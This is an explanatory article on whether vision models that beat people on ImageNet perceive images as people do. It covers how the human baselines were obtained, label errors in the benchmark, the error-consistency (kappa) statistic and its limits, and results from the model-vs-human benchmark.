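# How vision models that outscore humans differ from humans in what they perceive

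## What image benchmarks measure and how people were outscored

An image classifier is a computer program that names what a picture shows, choosing from a fixed list. In 2015 a classifier first scored better than a person on the best-known test of this ability, and the leading programs now match or beat people on that test and many others. Psychologists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have since been asking whether these programs also perceive pictures as people do. The scores alone cannot answer that question, partly because of how the human scores were obtained.

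### How a classifier works

To build a classifier, developers gather a training set, a large number of pictures that each have a label giving the correct name. They run these pictures through a neural network, which is a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. After each batch of pictures, a training procedure adjusts those numbers slightly to bring the network's outputs closer to the labels. The developers then measure accuracy on a test set of pictures not used in training.

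The network turns the picture's pixels into one list of numbers after another. These lists are the model's *representation* of the picture. A last step converts the representation into a score for each possible category, and the category with the highest score is the model's answer.

Most vision models use one of two designs. A *convolutional network* slides small pattern detectors across the picture and combines their outputs, layer by layer, into larger patterns. A *vision transformer* cuts the picture into square patches and computes at every layer how much each patch should contribute to the encoding of the others. *CLIP*, a training method OpenAI released in 2021, works with either design. It trains an image network and a text network together on captioned pictures from the internet. The two networks can then classify a picture by finding the category name whose encoding is closest to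 the picture's.

The best-known test is ImageNet. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, puts the full collection at over 14 million hand-labelled pictures in more than 20,000 categories. The categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. From 2010 to 2017, an annual competition used 1,000 of them, with about 1.2 million pictures for training, 50,000 for validation (checking a model during development) and 100,000 for the final test. Researchers usually mean this smaller version when they refer to ImageNet.

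*Top-1 accuracy* is the share of pictures for which the model's highest-scoring category matches the label. *Top-5 accuracy* is the share for which the label is among the five highest-scoring categories. The competition ranked entries by top-5 error, and the winning figure fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, 6.7% in 2014 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers ended the contest.

Because the training and test pictures come from the same collection, quirks in how they were collected tend to appear in both. If most photographs of a certain fish show an angler holding it, the angler's hands predict the label. A feature that predicts the label in the test data but is not what the task's designers meant to test is called a *shortcut*. Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, found that the best models exploit biases created by the way ImageNet's makers gathered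 its labels. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that vision transformers often rely on backgrounds and watermarks.

Cropping gives a rough idea of how much an object's surroundings contribute to a model's accuracy. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, cropped ImageNet pictures to regions that held exactly one labelled object and covered 82% of the picture on average. The accuracy of EVA-02, a top-scoring vision transformer, fell from 91.4% on whole pictures to 77.8% on the crops. Some of the drop may come from the unusual framing, since the model had trained on whole pictures.

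Researchers also look for shortcuts using *out-of-distribution images*, which are test images of a kind absent or rare in the model's training data, such as sketches, silhouettes or objects seen from strange angles. A feature that happened to work on ordinary photographs often fails on these images.

### One annotator and the 5.1% figure

The human accuracy on ImageNet that everyone compared models with comes from the competition's organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues. For *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), they built a web page that showed one test picture beside a list of all 1,000 categories, each with 13 example photographs. The annotator had to click five categories. Untrained people do badly at this, mostly because they don't know that the right category is on the list, so the organisers relied on two people who had practised.

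One of the two annotators practised on 500 pictures, then labelled 1,500 test pictures at roughly one a minute and got 5.1% wrong. GoogLeNet, the convolutional network that won in 2014, got 6.8% wrong on the same pictures. The other annotator practised on only 100 pictures, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong, against 5.8% for GoogLeNet. The better annotator's 5.1% became the figure for "human-level performance".

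Five months later, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reported in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* that a combination of six convolutional networks had a top-5 error of 4.94%. To their knowledge, this was the first published case of a machine surpassing people on this challenge. The networks' error rate was 0.16 percentage points below the human annotator's 5.1%, a difference of two or three pictures in a sample of 1,500. At that sample size, the 5.1% figure has a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 points either way, so the two results are statistically tied. A single annotator also may not represent people in general.

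Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general, and that on everyday categories machines still made errors in cases that were trivial for people. Other accounts sometimes omit these caveats. *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives about 5% without qualification as the error rate of a trained human, and credits ResNet, which won the ImageNet competition later in 2015, with beating it first.

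The annotator and GoogLeNet made different kinds of errors. Of the annotator's 76 or so errors, 28 came from confusing similar animals; ImageNet has around 120 breeds of dog. Another 18 occurred because the annotator did not realise that the category existed, and 12 involved pictures with several objects, only one of which counted as the label. Small or thin objects accounted for 22 of GoogLeNet's errors and none of the annotator's, while only 7 of GoogLeNet's errors were fine-grained. Russakovsky and colleagues think people do well on small objects because they use context, as when they infer that a few barely visible feathers near a hand belong to a quill. So people rely on an object's surroundings too, and whether this counts as a shortcut depends on what the test is for.

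Some of the benchmark's labels are wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues found about 5 wrong labels in their 1,500 pictures, or 0.3%, which is twice the margin by which the machines beat the human score. Later audits found many more. Volkov and colleagues went through all 50,000 validation pictures and judged about 12% of the labels wrong, including those on the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the pictures show things from more than one category. One picture labeled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. The team also found that a snake labeled "Saharan horned viper" was a sidewinder, by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because Russakovsky's 2014 count came from inspecting mistakes on a small test sample, while Volkov's 2026 team also revised the definitions of the categories.

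A model can also learn the quirks of faulty labels. Correcting the labels barely changes EVA-02's score, from 91.3% to 91.4%, but raises that of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose chat model that accepts images, from 72.5% to 77.6%. On single-label pictures whose old label was wrong, GPT-5.4 is right 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%, although EVA-02 is far ahead overall. This fits the suspicion in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) that the field may have begun to overfit to the labelling procedure. Recent models' gains shrank when they were scored on that paper's new labels. However, the annotators in the 2026 comparison could consult chat models' predictions while checking the new labels, which may have biased them in favour of such models.

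### Five labellers and a better answer key

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) provides the most careful human baseline on ImageNet. It criticises both standard measures. Top-1 accuracy marks "laptop" wrong for a picture of a desk with a laptop on it if the label is "desk". Top-5 accuracy makes some distinctions trivial. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a model that recognises a turtle can use its five guesses to name them all. The paper instead uses *multi-label accuracy*, which gives each picture a set of correct labels and accepts a single answer if it is in the set.

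To build the sets, three of the authors spent three months judging 182,597 distinct predictions that 72 models had made on 40,683 pictures. Under the new measure, the median model scored 8.9 points above its top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points below its top-5 accuracy.

Five people, all of them authors, then trained for the full task. They practised on groups they found hard, such as terriers and monkeys, with immediate feedback, consulted a judge of dog competitions, and wrote a guide that covered 431 categories. While labelling they could look at 100 example pictures per category, where the 2014 annotators had 13. Each of them labelled the same 2,000 pictures, at a median of 26 seconds per picture. Half the pictures came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer test set whose makers had followed the original collection procedure closely. Some of the results, as multi-label accuracy in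 per cent:

| | ImageNet, all categories | ImageNetV2, all categories | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| Best model tested | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Labeller A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Labeller C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Labeller E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

On the original test, the best model was more accurate than two of the five labellers and less accurate than the other three. Its accuracy fell by about six points on ImageNetV2, while no labeller's changed by more than one point. When the animal categories were excluded, leaving 590 categories of inanimate objects, every labeller beat every model. Shankar and colleagues also found that their labellers were 3 to 9 points more accurate than the models of early 2015, so by this measure the first claims of superhuman accuracy, made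 at that time, were premature.

People and models also missed different pictures. All five labellers missed the same ten pictures, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models missed the same 27, including 19 of objects such as a cup and a nail. Only two pictures were on both lists.

The five people tested were authors who had spent a year working on ImageNet, so they were not typical. Three of them had already seen the test pictures while creating the answer key, and they waited six months before the test so their memory of the pictures would fade. The two who had never seen the pictures, D and E, each scored higher than the best model on both sets, so memory cannot explain the human lead.

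Models have since caught up on this test. Vasudevan and colleagues (2022) report in *When does dough become a bagel?* that the best scored above 97% by 2022. They reviewed every remaining mistake of a few top models and decided that nearly half were not mistakes, while 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer. In a survey of hundreds of models, Linsley and colleagues found that 111 scored within the human range on the multi-label test and four, all from the EVA family, scored above it. The claim that machines outscore people on ImageNet was shaky in 2015 but is now true of a few models, given a reasonable answer key.

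### What makes a comparison fair

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies to machines the distinction that is psychologists' main tool for comparing minds that cannot take the same test. *Competence* is the internal knowledge or capacity that explains an ability, and *performance* is what a system does when tested. Babies drop toys as if they had no notion of gravity, yet they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so they know something about gravity that their poor hand control keeps them from showing. The distinction can also help confirm that two minds differ in competence. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in case only the vocal tract kept chimpanzees from speaking, and Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

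Some of the 2014 annotator's errors were failures of performance only, such as overlooking a category but agreeing at once when a colleague pointed it out. Others came from a lack of knowledge, such as being unable to tell two terriers apart. The 5.1% error rate counts both kinds together. A model, for its part, must pick from a fixed list even when a person would call the picture something else. It also receives an image that is equally sharp everywhere, whereas human vision is sharp only at the centre of gaze. Firestone recommends putting human limits on machines, putting machine limits on people, or giving each a version of the task that suits it, and then checking whether the difference remains.

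The opposite mistake is to score a machine against an inflated idea of what people can do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this "anthropofabulation", a word it takes from Cameron Buckner. The obvious remedy is to measure how well people do on the same pictures.

One of three things the experimenter has to fix is the choice of answers. In a *forced-choice* task, every observer must pick from the same short list, so nobody fails through not knowing the options. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) used data from an experiment with 16 everyday categories, such as car, dog and chair. To get a comparable answer from a model trained on 1,000 categories, it averaged the model's probabilities over all the fine categories within each broad one, so that every breed counts towards "dog". The comparison therefore doesn't test whether observers can tell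 breeds apart. A shorter list also makes guesses more likely to be right, since chance accuracy is 6.25% with 16 options and 50% with two.

The gap between 5.1% and 12.0% for two annotators with different amounts of practice suggests that training in the categories also matters. Viewing time matters too. A standard network runs the same fixed calculation once for every picture, however hard the picture is, whereas Shankar and colleagues' labellers took anything from a couple of seconds to 40 minutes. Experimenters often flash the picture for a fraction of a second (200 milliseconds in the data that Geirhos and colleagues used), and many follow it with a *mask*, a burst of visual noise that cuts short the brain's further processing. These limits bring people closer to the machine's situation, but they also prevent the experiment from testing human vision at its best.

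### Objects in unusual poses

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) shows how much viewing time can matter. The experiment used 147 pictures, rendered without a background from 3D models of 51 ImageNet objects, both upright and rotated. For each picture, the observer chose between two names. Half of the 24 human participants saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150 milliseconds, followed by a mask. All of them then repeated the task with unlimited viewing time and took two seconds per picture on average.

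Five leading vision networks averaged 99.6% on upright objects, while people scored 98.0% with unlimited time and 90.2% with 40 milliseconds. On rotated objects, the networks' average fell to 67.1%, close to the 69.8% that people scored with 40 milliseconds. People scored 88.4% with 150 milliseconds and 98.9% with unlimited time.

The choice of poses favoured the people somewhat. The team used another network, EfficientNet, to find the rotated poses and deliberately included many that it got wrong. Those poses were hard for the other networks too. On the poses that EfficientNet labelled correctly, the five networks averaged 80.0%, still well short of the near-perfect score of people with unlimited time. Among chat models of that generation, GPT-4o scored 84.8% on rotated objects, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, level with people who had unlimited time.

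Whether people beat vision networks at this task therefore depends on whether they see the image for 40 milliseconds or two seconds. The longer time is appropriate for measuring what human vision can do, while the flash followed by a mask is better for testing whether the first rapid sweep of signals through the brain resembles a network's single pass. Ollikka and colleagues raise the issue of viewing time with an earlier study, in which networks were closing the gap with people on distorted pictures but people had only 200 milliseconds. They also note that much of the human improvement comes between 40 and 150 milliseconds, too early for eye movements to explain it. Their main candidate explanations are the gradual build-up of evidence and *recurrent* processing, in which later stages of the visual system send signals back to earlier ones. The networks they tested have no equivalent and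 would not benefit from more time.

### Four claims about likeness

The claim that a model sees as people do can mean at least four things, each harder to establish than the one before. *Same accuracy* means that the model and people get the same share of pictures right. *Same errors* means that they get the same pictures wrong. *Same features* means that they reach their answers from the same properties of the picture, such as an object's outline or surface pattern. *Same concepts* means that they group things the same way, including things new to both. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested for same concepts by comparing where models and people draw the boundaries between categories, and found large mismatches.

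Benchmarks test only the first claim. Suppose two programs have to tell cats from dogs in a test set of ten pictures. One uses the ears, answering "cat" if they are pointed and "dog" if they are floppy. The other uses only the setting, answering "cat" if the picture was taken indoors and "dog" if it was taken outdoors.

| Pictures | What they show | Ear program | Setting program |
|---|---|---|---|
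| 3 | cats with pointed ears, indoors | right | right |
| 1 | cat with folded ears, indoors | wrong | right |
| 1 | cat with pointed ears, outdoors | right | wrong |
| 3 | dogs with floppy ears, outdoors | right | right |
| 1 | dog with pointed ears, outdoors | wrong | right |
| 1 | dog with floppy ears, indoors | right | wrong |

Both programs score 80%, but they have no errors in common. The score can't reveal this, because there are 45 ways to get two pictures out of ten wrong and all of them give 80%. The rotated objects are a real example. People at 40 milliseconds and the five networks were about equally accurate, but they tended to miss different pictures. All five networks labelled a stretcher "matchstick", a mistake most people avoided, while most people mistook a jellyfish for a lampshade and all five networks got it right.

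Shared errors would not prove shared features either. If we moved the folded-eared cat outdoors and the pointed-eared dog indoors, and put the other two misfits back in their usual settings, the two programs would fail on exactly the same two pictures. One would still use only the ears and the other only the setting. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the sorting algorithms Quicksort and Mergesort always produce the same output through different steps. They therefore treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a similar *strategy*, the procedure that leads from image to answer.

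Lower accuracy can show that a viewer lacks the relevant concepts only if the viewing conditions are equal. A person who sees a picture for 40 milliseconds makes errors they would not make in two seconds, even though they have the same concepts in both cases.

A different set of pictures distinguishes the ear program from the setting program. If all ten animals are photographed outdoors, the ear program still gets eight right, but the setting program labels every picture "dog" and gets five right.

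## Error consistency: how it is computed and when it can be trusted

The ear program and the setting program both scored 80%, yet they had no errors in common. *Error consistency*, written κ (kappa), measures how much two observers tend to be right and wrong on the same images, beyond the agreement expected by chance from their accuracies. Geirhos and colleagues proposed it in 2020 for comparing people with convolutional networks, and it has become the standard measure for this. They adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a 1960 statistic for how well two raters agree. Comparing observers trial by trial is also an old idea. In 1964 the hearing researcher David Green argued that a theory of perception should predict the response to each single stimulus, and that accuracy would stop being a good test once the theories improved.

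### From right and wrong to κ

Both observers classify the same images, and the experimenter marks each answer right or wrong. Suppose a person and a network each name 200 silhouettes. The person gets 150 right, an accuracy of 0.75, and the network gets 108 right, an accuracy of 0.54. These were the average accuracies of people and convolutional networks in a silhouette experiment that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, but the overlaps in this table are only an illustration.

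| | Network right | Network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 89 | 61 | 150 |
| Person wrong | 19 | 31 | 50 |
| Total | 108 | 92 | 200 |

*Observed agreement* is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. Here it is (89 + 31) / 200 = 0.60.

Much of this agreement would occur even if the errors of one observer had nothing to do with the errors of the other. Call the two accuracies p₁ and p₂. Two independent observers are both right on a share p₁ × p₂ of the images and both wrong on a share (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂), so

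chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 0.405 + 0.115 = 0.52.

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = 0.08 / 0.48 ≈ 0.17.

In terms of images, chance predicts 104 agreements and the pair has 120. That is 16 extra out of a conceivable 96.

A κ of 1 means the two observers miss exactly the same images. A κ of 0 means their errors overlap as much as chance predicts, and a negative κ means they overlap less. The ear and setting programs agreed on 60% of the pictures, while chance predicts 68%, so their κ was −0.25. With the four misfit animals moved, κ was 1, even though the programs used different strategies.

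### The ceiling that accuracy imposes

In the silhouette example, κ could not have reached 1. The person was right on 42 more images than the network, so the two had to disagree on at least 42. The highest possible observed agreement was 0.79 (1 minus the difference between their accuracies), so κ could be at most 0.27 / 0.48, or about 0.56. The illustrative κ of 0.17 is about 30% of that maximum.

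The limit becomes severe when a model is much more accurate than people. The next table assumes a person with an accuracy of 0.72. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports this as the human average on *model-vs-human*, a benchmark of distorted and stylised pictures.

| Model's accuracy | Lowest possible κ | Highest possible κ |
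|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | −0.39 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | −0.17 | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | −0.09 | 0.24 |
| 0.98 | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Out of 100 images, the model with an accuracy of 0.98 misses 2 and the person misses 28. Even if both of the model's misses are among the person's 28, the two disagree on the other 26. Observed agreement is then 0.74 and chance agreement is 0.71, so κ is 0.10, the highest value possible with these two accuracies.

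When exactly one observer is perfect, κ is 0 however the other performs. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof. If the model is always right, it agrees with the person exactly when the person is right, so observed agreement equals the person's accuracy, p₁. Chance agreement is p₁ × 1 + (1 − p₁) × 0, which is also p₁. The numerator of κ is observed agreement minus chance agreement, so κ is 0. If both observers are perfect, the formula divides zero by zero and κ is undefined.

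Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, show that κ is a rescaled covariance, so it measures whether a model tends to be right on the images that people tend to get right. They infer that κ and accuracy can vary independently, but this is true only within the limits in the table, which narrow as the model approaches a perfect score. If a model's κ with people falls while its accuracy rises above theirs, the fall may be due only to how κ is calculated.

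### What a κ of zero implies

Two decision makers may use the same strategy and still have zero error consistency, although Geirhos and colleagues wrote in 2020 that zero consistency rules this out. Suppose a program names every picture in a test correctly but misses 28% of them when they are blurred. The κ between the two runs is 0 because the first run has no errors, even though the procedure never changed. The two runs did have different inputs, but so do people and models, since a person who sees a picture for 200 milliseconds takes in less of it than the model receives.

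Random slips are another reason, and they matter even when accuracies match. If two people recognise every picture in the same way but each press the wrong key on a random tenth of the trials, their κ will be close to 0. Wolff and colleagues expect such slips and lapses of attention to make up a larger share of people's errors when people have longer to look.

The κ between people and a model therefore means little without the κ between pairs of people on the same images. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) makes this point using the human data from model-vs-human. In 11 of the benchmark's 65 distortion conditions, people did not score significantly above chance. The κ between people also dropped sharply under the most severe distortions, so a low κ between people and a model there can't be attributed to the model in particular.

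The evidence behind the 2020 claim also looks different once the ceilings are worked out. Geirhos and colleagues found κ values near zero between people and 16 networks in two experiments. One used line drawings and the other used *cue-conflict images*, which have the shape of one class and the texture of another. Counting the shape as the right answer for cue-conflict images, the accuracies were far apart:

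| | People's average accuracy | Networks' average accuracy | Highest possible κ for a typical network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line drawings | 0.87 | 0.23 | about 0.09 |
| Cue-conflict images | 0.78 | 0.18 | about 0.12 |

On the cue-conflict images, the measured κ between people and ResNet-50 was 0.068, more than half of the maximum their accuracies allowed. Pairs of people had similar accuracies, which allowed a much wider range of κ, so comparing their κ directly with the networks' was biased against the networks. It was still reasonable to conclude that people and these networks worked differently, because a procedure that gets 18% right can hardly be the same as one that gets 78% right. But the accuracies already showed this, so κ could add little. A κ near zero is informative only if the accuracies would have allowed a much higher one, as they did for the silhouettes.

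### The copy model

Klein and colleagues make κ easier to interpret by imagining that one observer copies from the other. On each image, the copier copies the other's outcome, right or wrong, with probability c, and otherwise answers independently. If both observers have the same accuracy, they agree on all the copied images and agree at the chance rate on the rest. Observed agreement therefore exceeds chance agreement by c × (1 − chance agreement). Dividing this excess by (1 − chance agreement) gives κ = c. Two equally accurate observers with a κ of 0.3 thus agree as often as if one had copied 30% of its outcomes from the other.

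If the accuracies differ, κ is c multiplied by a mismatch factor f. With a for the accuracy of the observer who is copied from and b for the copier's overall accuracy,

f = 2a(1 − a) / (a + b − 2ab).

In the silhouette example, if the network copies from the person, f is 0.375 / 0.48, or 0.78, and the κ of 0.17 corresponds to copying 21% of the outcomes. If the person copies from the network, f is 1.04 and the same κ corresponds to copying 16%. So when accuracies differ, the share of copied outcomes that κ corresponds to depends on which of the two is copying.

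The copy model also helps explain the ceiling. A vision model that is right 98% of the time can copy at most 7% of the outcomes of a person who is right 72% of the time. Because 28% of the person's outcomes are errors, copying more would push the vision model's error rate above 2%.

Klein and colleagues recommend using images that people get right half the time, because f is then 1 whatever the model's accuracy, and κ is the share of copied outcomes. This makes κ easier to interpret. But a model that is right 90% of the time can still copy at most a fifth of the outcomes of someone who is right half the time, so κ cannot exceed 0.20.

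### How precise a measured κ is

A single image can shift κ noticeably in a small experiment, and many studies have reported κ without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimate the margin by *bootstrapping*. From an experiment with 400 trials, they draw 400 trials at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear several times and others not at all. They compute κ on this set and repeat the process many times. The middle 95% of the κ values form the confidence interval.

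They used the copy model to simulate pairs of observers with a true κ of 0.5 to learn how many trials an experiment needs. With 400 trials, the interval was still about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference that model-vs-human had found between people and machines. The width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of trials, so the 160 silhouettes in the 2020 data would give an interval about 0.3 wide, and the 80 that Athreya and Malladi used in 2026 would give one about 0.45 wide. Intervals are wider still when accuracy is near 0 or 1. Small samples there also give values of κ that are too low on average, because one of the observers makes no errors in some resampled sets, which makes κ exactly 0.

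Klein and colleagues then reanalysed model-vs-human, a benchmark that ranks 52 models by their average κ with people. Each of its 17 experiments typically had four to six participants, and each condition had between 160 and 640 images. The benchmark averages κ over people, then over the strengths of each distortion, then over the experiments. The team resampled the trials 10,000 times, recalculated the ranking each time and compared it with the original. The average rank correlation, Kendall's τ, was 0.88. τ is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, so in a typical resample about 94% of the 1,326 pairs kept their order and about 80 swapped. The paper gives the share that kept their order as 88%, but that figure is τ.

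The broad order of the models is fairly stable, but each model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. In the reanalysis, people still agreed with one another more than models agreed with them. However, resampling only accounts for random variation, and does not correct for people being closer to each other in accuracy than to most of the models.

Rankings were less certain on *Brain-Score*, a benchmark of how closely networks resemble the brain that uses κ in one part. Brain-Score does not keep the models' answers to individual images, so Klein and colleagues simulated them with the copy model. First place was clear, but any of the top ten models could have been second.

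They advise collecting at least 1,000 trials per observer, aiming for an accuracy of about 75% and staying below 90%, and reporting confidence intervals. Geirhos and colleagues add that each person should see the images in a different random order. If everyone saw the same images last, their errors would overlap because of fatigue rather than vision.

The advice on accuracy conflicts with the case for giving people enough time. When people can look for two seconds, they make few errors, so there is little data on errors from which to estimate κ.

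Wolff and colleagues point out that the average κ between people, which researchers often treat as the ceiling for models, is not a strict upper limit. Suppose three people each miss 30 images out of 100. All three miss the same 20, and each person also misses 10 that the other two get right. The κ between any two people is 0.52. A model that misses only the 20 shared images has a κ of 0.74 with each person, because it makes none of the individual errors that lower agreement between people. The average can also hide large differences between pairs of people. Among Athreya and Malladi's ten observers, κ ranged from 0.150 to 0.812 across pairs, though with only 80 images, a good part of that spread may be noise.

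### Which wrong answer

κ depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong, so two different wrong answers to the same image count as agreement. If a person and a model both misclassify the same image of a bear, κ is the same whether the model calls it a dog or an oven. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, compare this to a multiple-choice exam. Two students who get the same questions wrong may have found them hard, but if they also choose the same wrong options, they probably share a misunderstanding.

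Their remedy is *misclassification agreement*, which applies Cohen's formula to the wrong labels:

1. Keep only the images that both observers got wrong.
2. Find the share on which they gave the same wrong label.
3. Work out the share expected by chance. For each category, multiply how often one observer used it on these images by how often the other did, and add up the results.
4. Subtract the chance share from the observed share, and divide by 1 minus the chance share.

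Suppose two observers misclassify the same 50 images and give the same wrong label to 20 of them, a share of 0.40. If each spreads its wrong answers evenly over the same ten categories, the share expected by chance is 0.10, and misclassification agreement is (0.40 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 0.33.

Either misclassification agreement or κ can be high while the other is low. In the 2024 comparison, pairs of observers with high κ but low misclassification agreement mostly came from heavily distorted images, on which both did badly. They missed the same images but gave different wrong answers, perhaps because they were guessing. Pairs with the opposite pattern were mostly very accurate and tended to make the same mistake on the few images that both missed.

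Having few errors makes misclassification agreement even less reliable than κ. If a person with an accuracy of 0.72 and a model with 0.98 classify 1,000 images, at most 20 images can enter the calculation. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues warn against relying on misclassification agreement when accuracy is nearly perfect. They also propose a coarser measure that compares how each observer's errors are distributed within each true category, such as how often bears are labelled dogs. This measure uses all of each observer's errors, and the two observers need not have seen the same images.

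Another option is to combine right and wrong answers in one score. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models, partly to study what happens when one model judges another. Two observers agree only if they give the same answer, and the score can use the probabilities a model assigns to all the options. People give only their choice, which is treated as having a probability of 1. The observers' accuracies still limit this score. With 16 options and accuracies of 0.72 and 0.98, its maximum is about 0.12, barely above the 0.10 for κ.

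### Shared errors without a shared strategy

Even with plenty of trials and well-matched accuracies, two observers can have a high κ without sharing a strategy, because some images are harder than others for almost any observer. The object may be tiny, the picture dark or the label wrong. Suppose two observers each get 95% of the images right in the easy half of a test and 45% right in the hard half, and their errors are independent within each half. Both score 70% overall, so chance agreement is 58%. But they agree on 90.5% of the easy images and 50.5% of the hard ones, or 70.5% overall, which gives a κ of 0.30 solely because they find the same half hard.

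Pooling mild and severe distortions would raise κ between almost any two observers, which is one reason to compute κ separately for each strength of distortion, as model-vs-human does.

Pictures differ in difficulty even within a single set of ordinary photographs. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, tested 11 very different models on ImageNet's validation pictures. All or nearly all of the models were right on 46.0% of the pictures and wrong on 11.5%, so only the remaining 42.5% could reveal differences between them. In a separate set of networks, the team changed one thing at a time, such as the design, the training procedure or the random starting point. Each altered network had a κ of around 0.7 with the original, and a completely different design lowered κ no more than a trivial change in the hardware settings did.

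When the team removed the "trivial" and "impossible" pictures, κ between models fell, in many cases almost to zero. They conclude that these pictures had caused the agreement and hidden real differences between the models. The method itself causes part of the fall, because any two of the models agreed on almost every removed picture. Still, two models that had learned the same procedure would have kept agreeing on the remaining pictures, and many pairs did not.

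People can often tell by eye which pictures are hard for a neural network. Meding and colleagues showed volunteers with no background in machine learning pairs of pictures, one trivial and one impossible, and asked which would be easier for a network. The volunteers chose correctly 81% of the time. If the same visible properties also make a picture hard for people, they will raise κ between a person and a network even if the two otherwise have little in common.

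## Do people and machines fail on the same images?

Since 2020, several teams have shown people and vision models the same images and calculated the κ between them. Two people generally agreed more about which images are hard than a person and a model did. This difference has three possible reasons. People and models may take in different information from the same image. Their accuracies may differ, which limits how high κ can go. Or they may use different strategies, in which case the disagreement would remain even with the same information and accuracy.

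### Sixteen networks with similar errors

Geirhos and colleagues' 2020 comparison used data from ten people who had each sorted 1,280 cue-conflict images, 160 line drawings and 160 silhouettes into 16 categories, seeing each image for 200 milliseconds. The team gave the same images to 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The κ between networks and people was higher on silhouettes than on the other two sets. On those two sets it was close to zero, but also close to the highest value it could have reached, which was low.

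The networks had much more in common with each other. In all three experiments, κ was higher between networks than between people. The highest value, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in design and have 121 and 18 layers. Networks with low accuracy can still have a high κ, and two with equally low accuracy reach 1 if they get the same images right. The few images that one network got right were largely the ones that the others got right too.

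The comparison included CORnet-S, a recurrent network modelled on the primate visual system, which led the Brain-Score benchmark at the time. On cue-conflict images, its κ with people was 0.066, compared with 0.068 for the standard network ResNet-50 and 0.080 for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The κ between people was 0.331. The differences between the three networks mean little, because the ceiling for the networks was roughly 0.12. The κ between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 was 0.711, which shows that adding recurrence had barely changed which images the network got wrong.

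Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not have consistently more humanlike errors. Their κ with people was higher on silhouettes, no different on cue-conflict images and line drawings, and lower on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The silhouette result may be partly because better networks were closer to human accuracy. The photograph result is based on only two people, and there were few errors to compare because humans and networks alike got about 96% of the photographs right.

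### Seventeen datasets and 52 models

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) introduced the model-vs-human benchmark, which covers many more images and models. Five of its 17 datasets each use a single kind of image: sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images, and photographs repainted in the style of a painting. The other twelve distort photographs, mostly at several strengths, with, for example, noise, blur, low contrast or rotation. An earlier study had shown each person different distorted photographs, which made it impossible to calculate κ, so the team reran those twelve experiments with the same images for several people. In total, 90 people gave 85,120 answers in a darkened room, seeing each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask.

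Of the 52 models, 24 were standard convolutional networks. The rest differed from these in design, training method or the amount of training data, which ranged from about a million pictures to a billion.

The best models were at least as accurate as people on most of the datasets, at least when people had only 200 milliseconds to see each picture. The amount of training data made the largest difference to accuracy, while learning from unlabelled pictures made almost no difference. One group of networks trained without labels, SimCLR, did unusually well on some distortions, but networks trained with labels did just as well when their training pictures were cropped, recoloured and blurred in the same way. *Adversarial training*, which trains a network on slightly altered pictures to keep its answers stable, made networks worse at handling larger changes. For example, rotating the pictures by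 90 degrees cut these networks' accuracy by 50%.

The models' errors remained different from people's. Most models still agreed with each other about which images were hard, including models trained with and without labels. More training data brought the models' errors closer to people's on some datasets but not on others.

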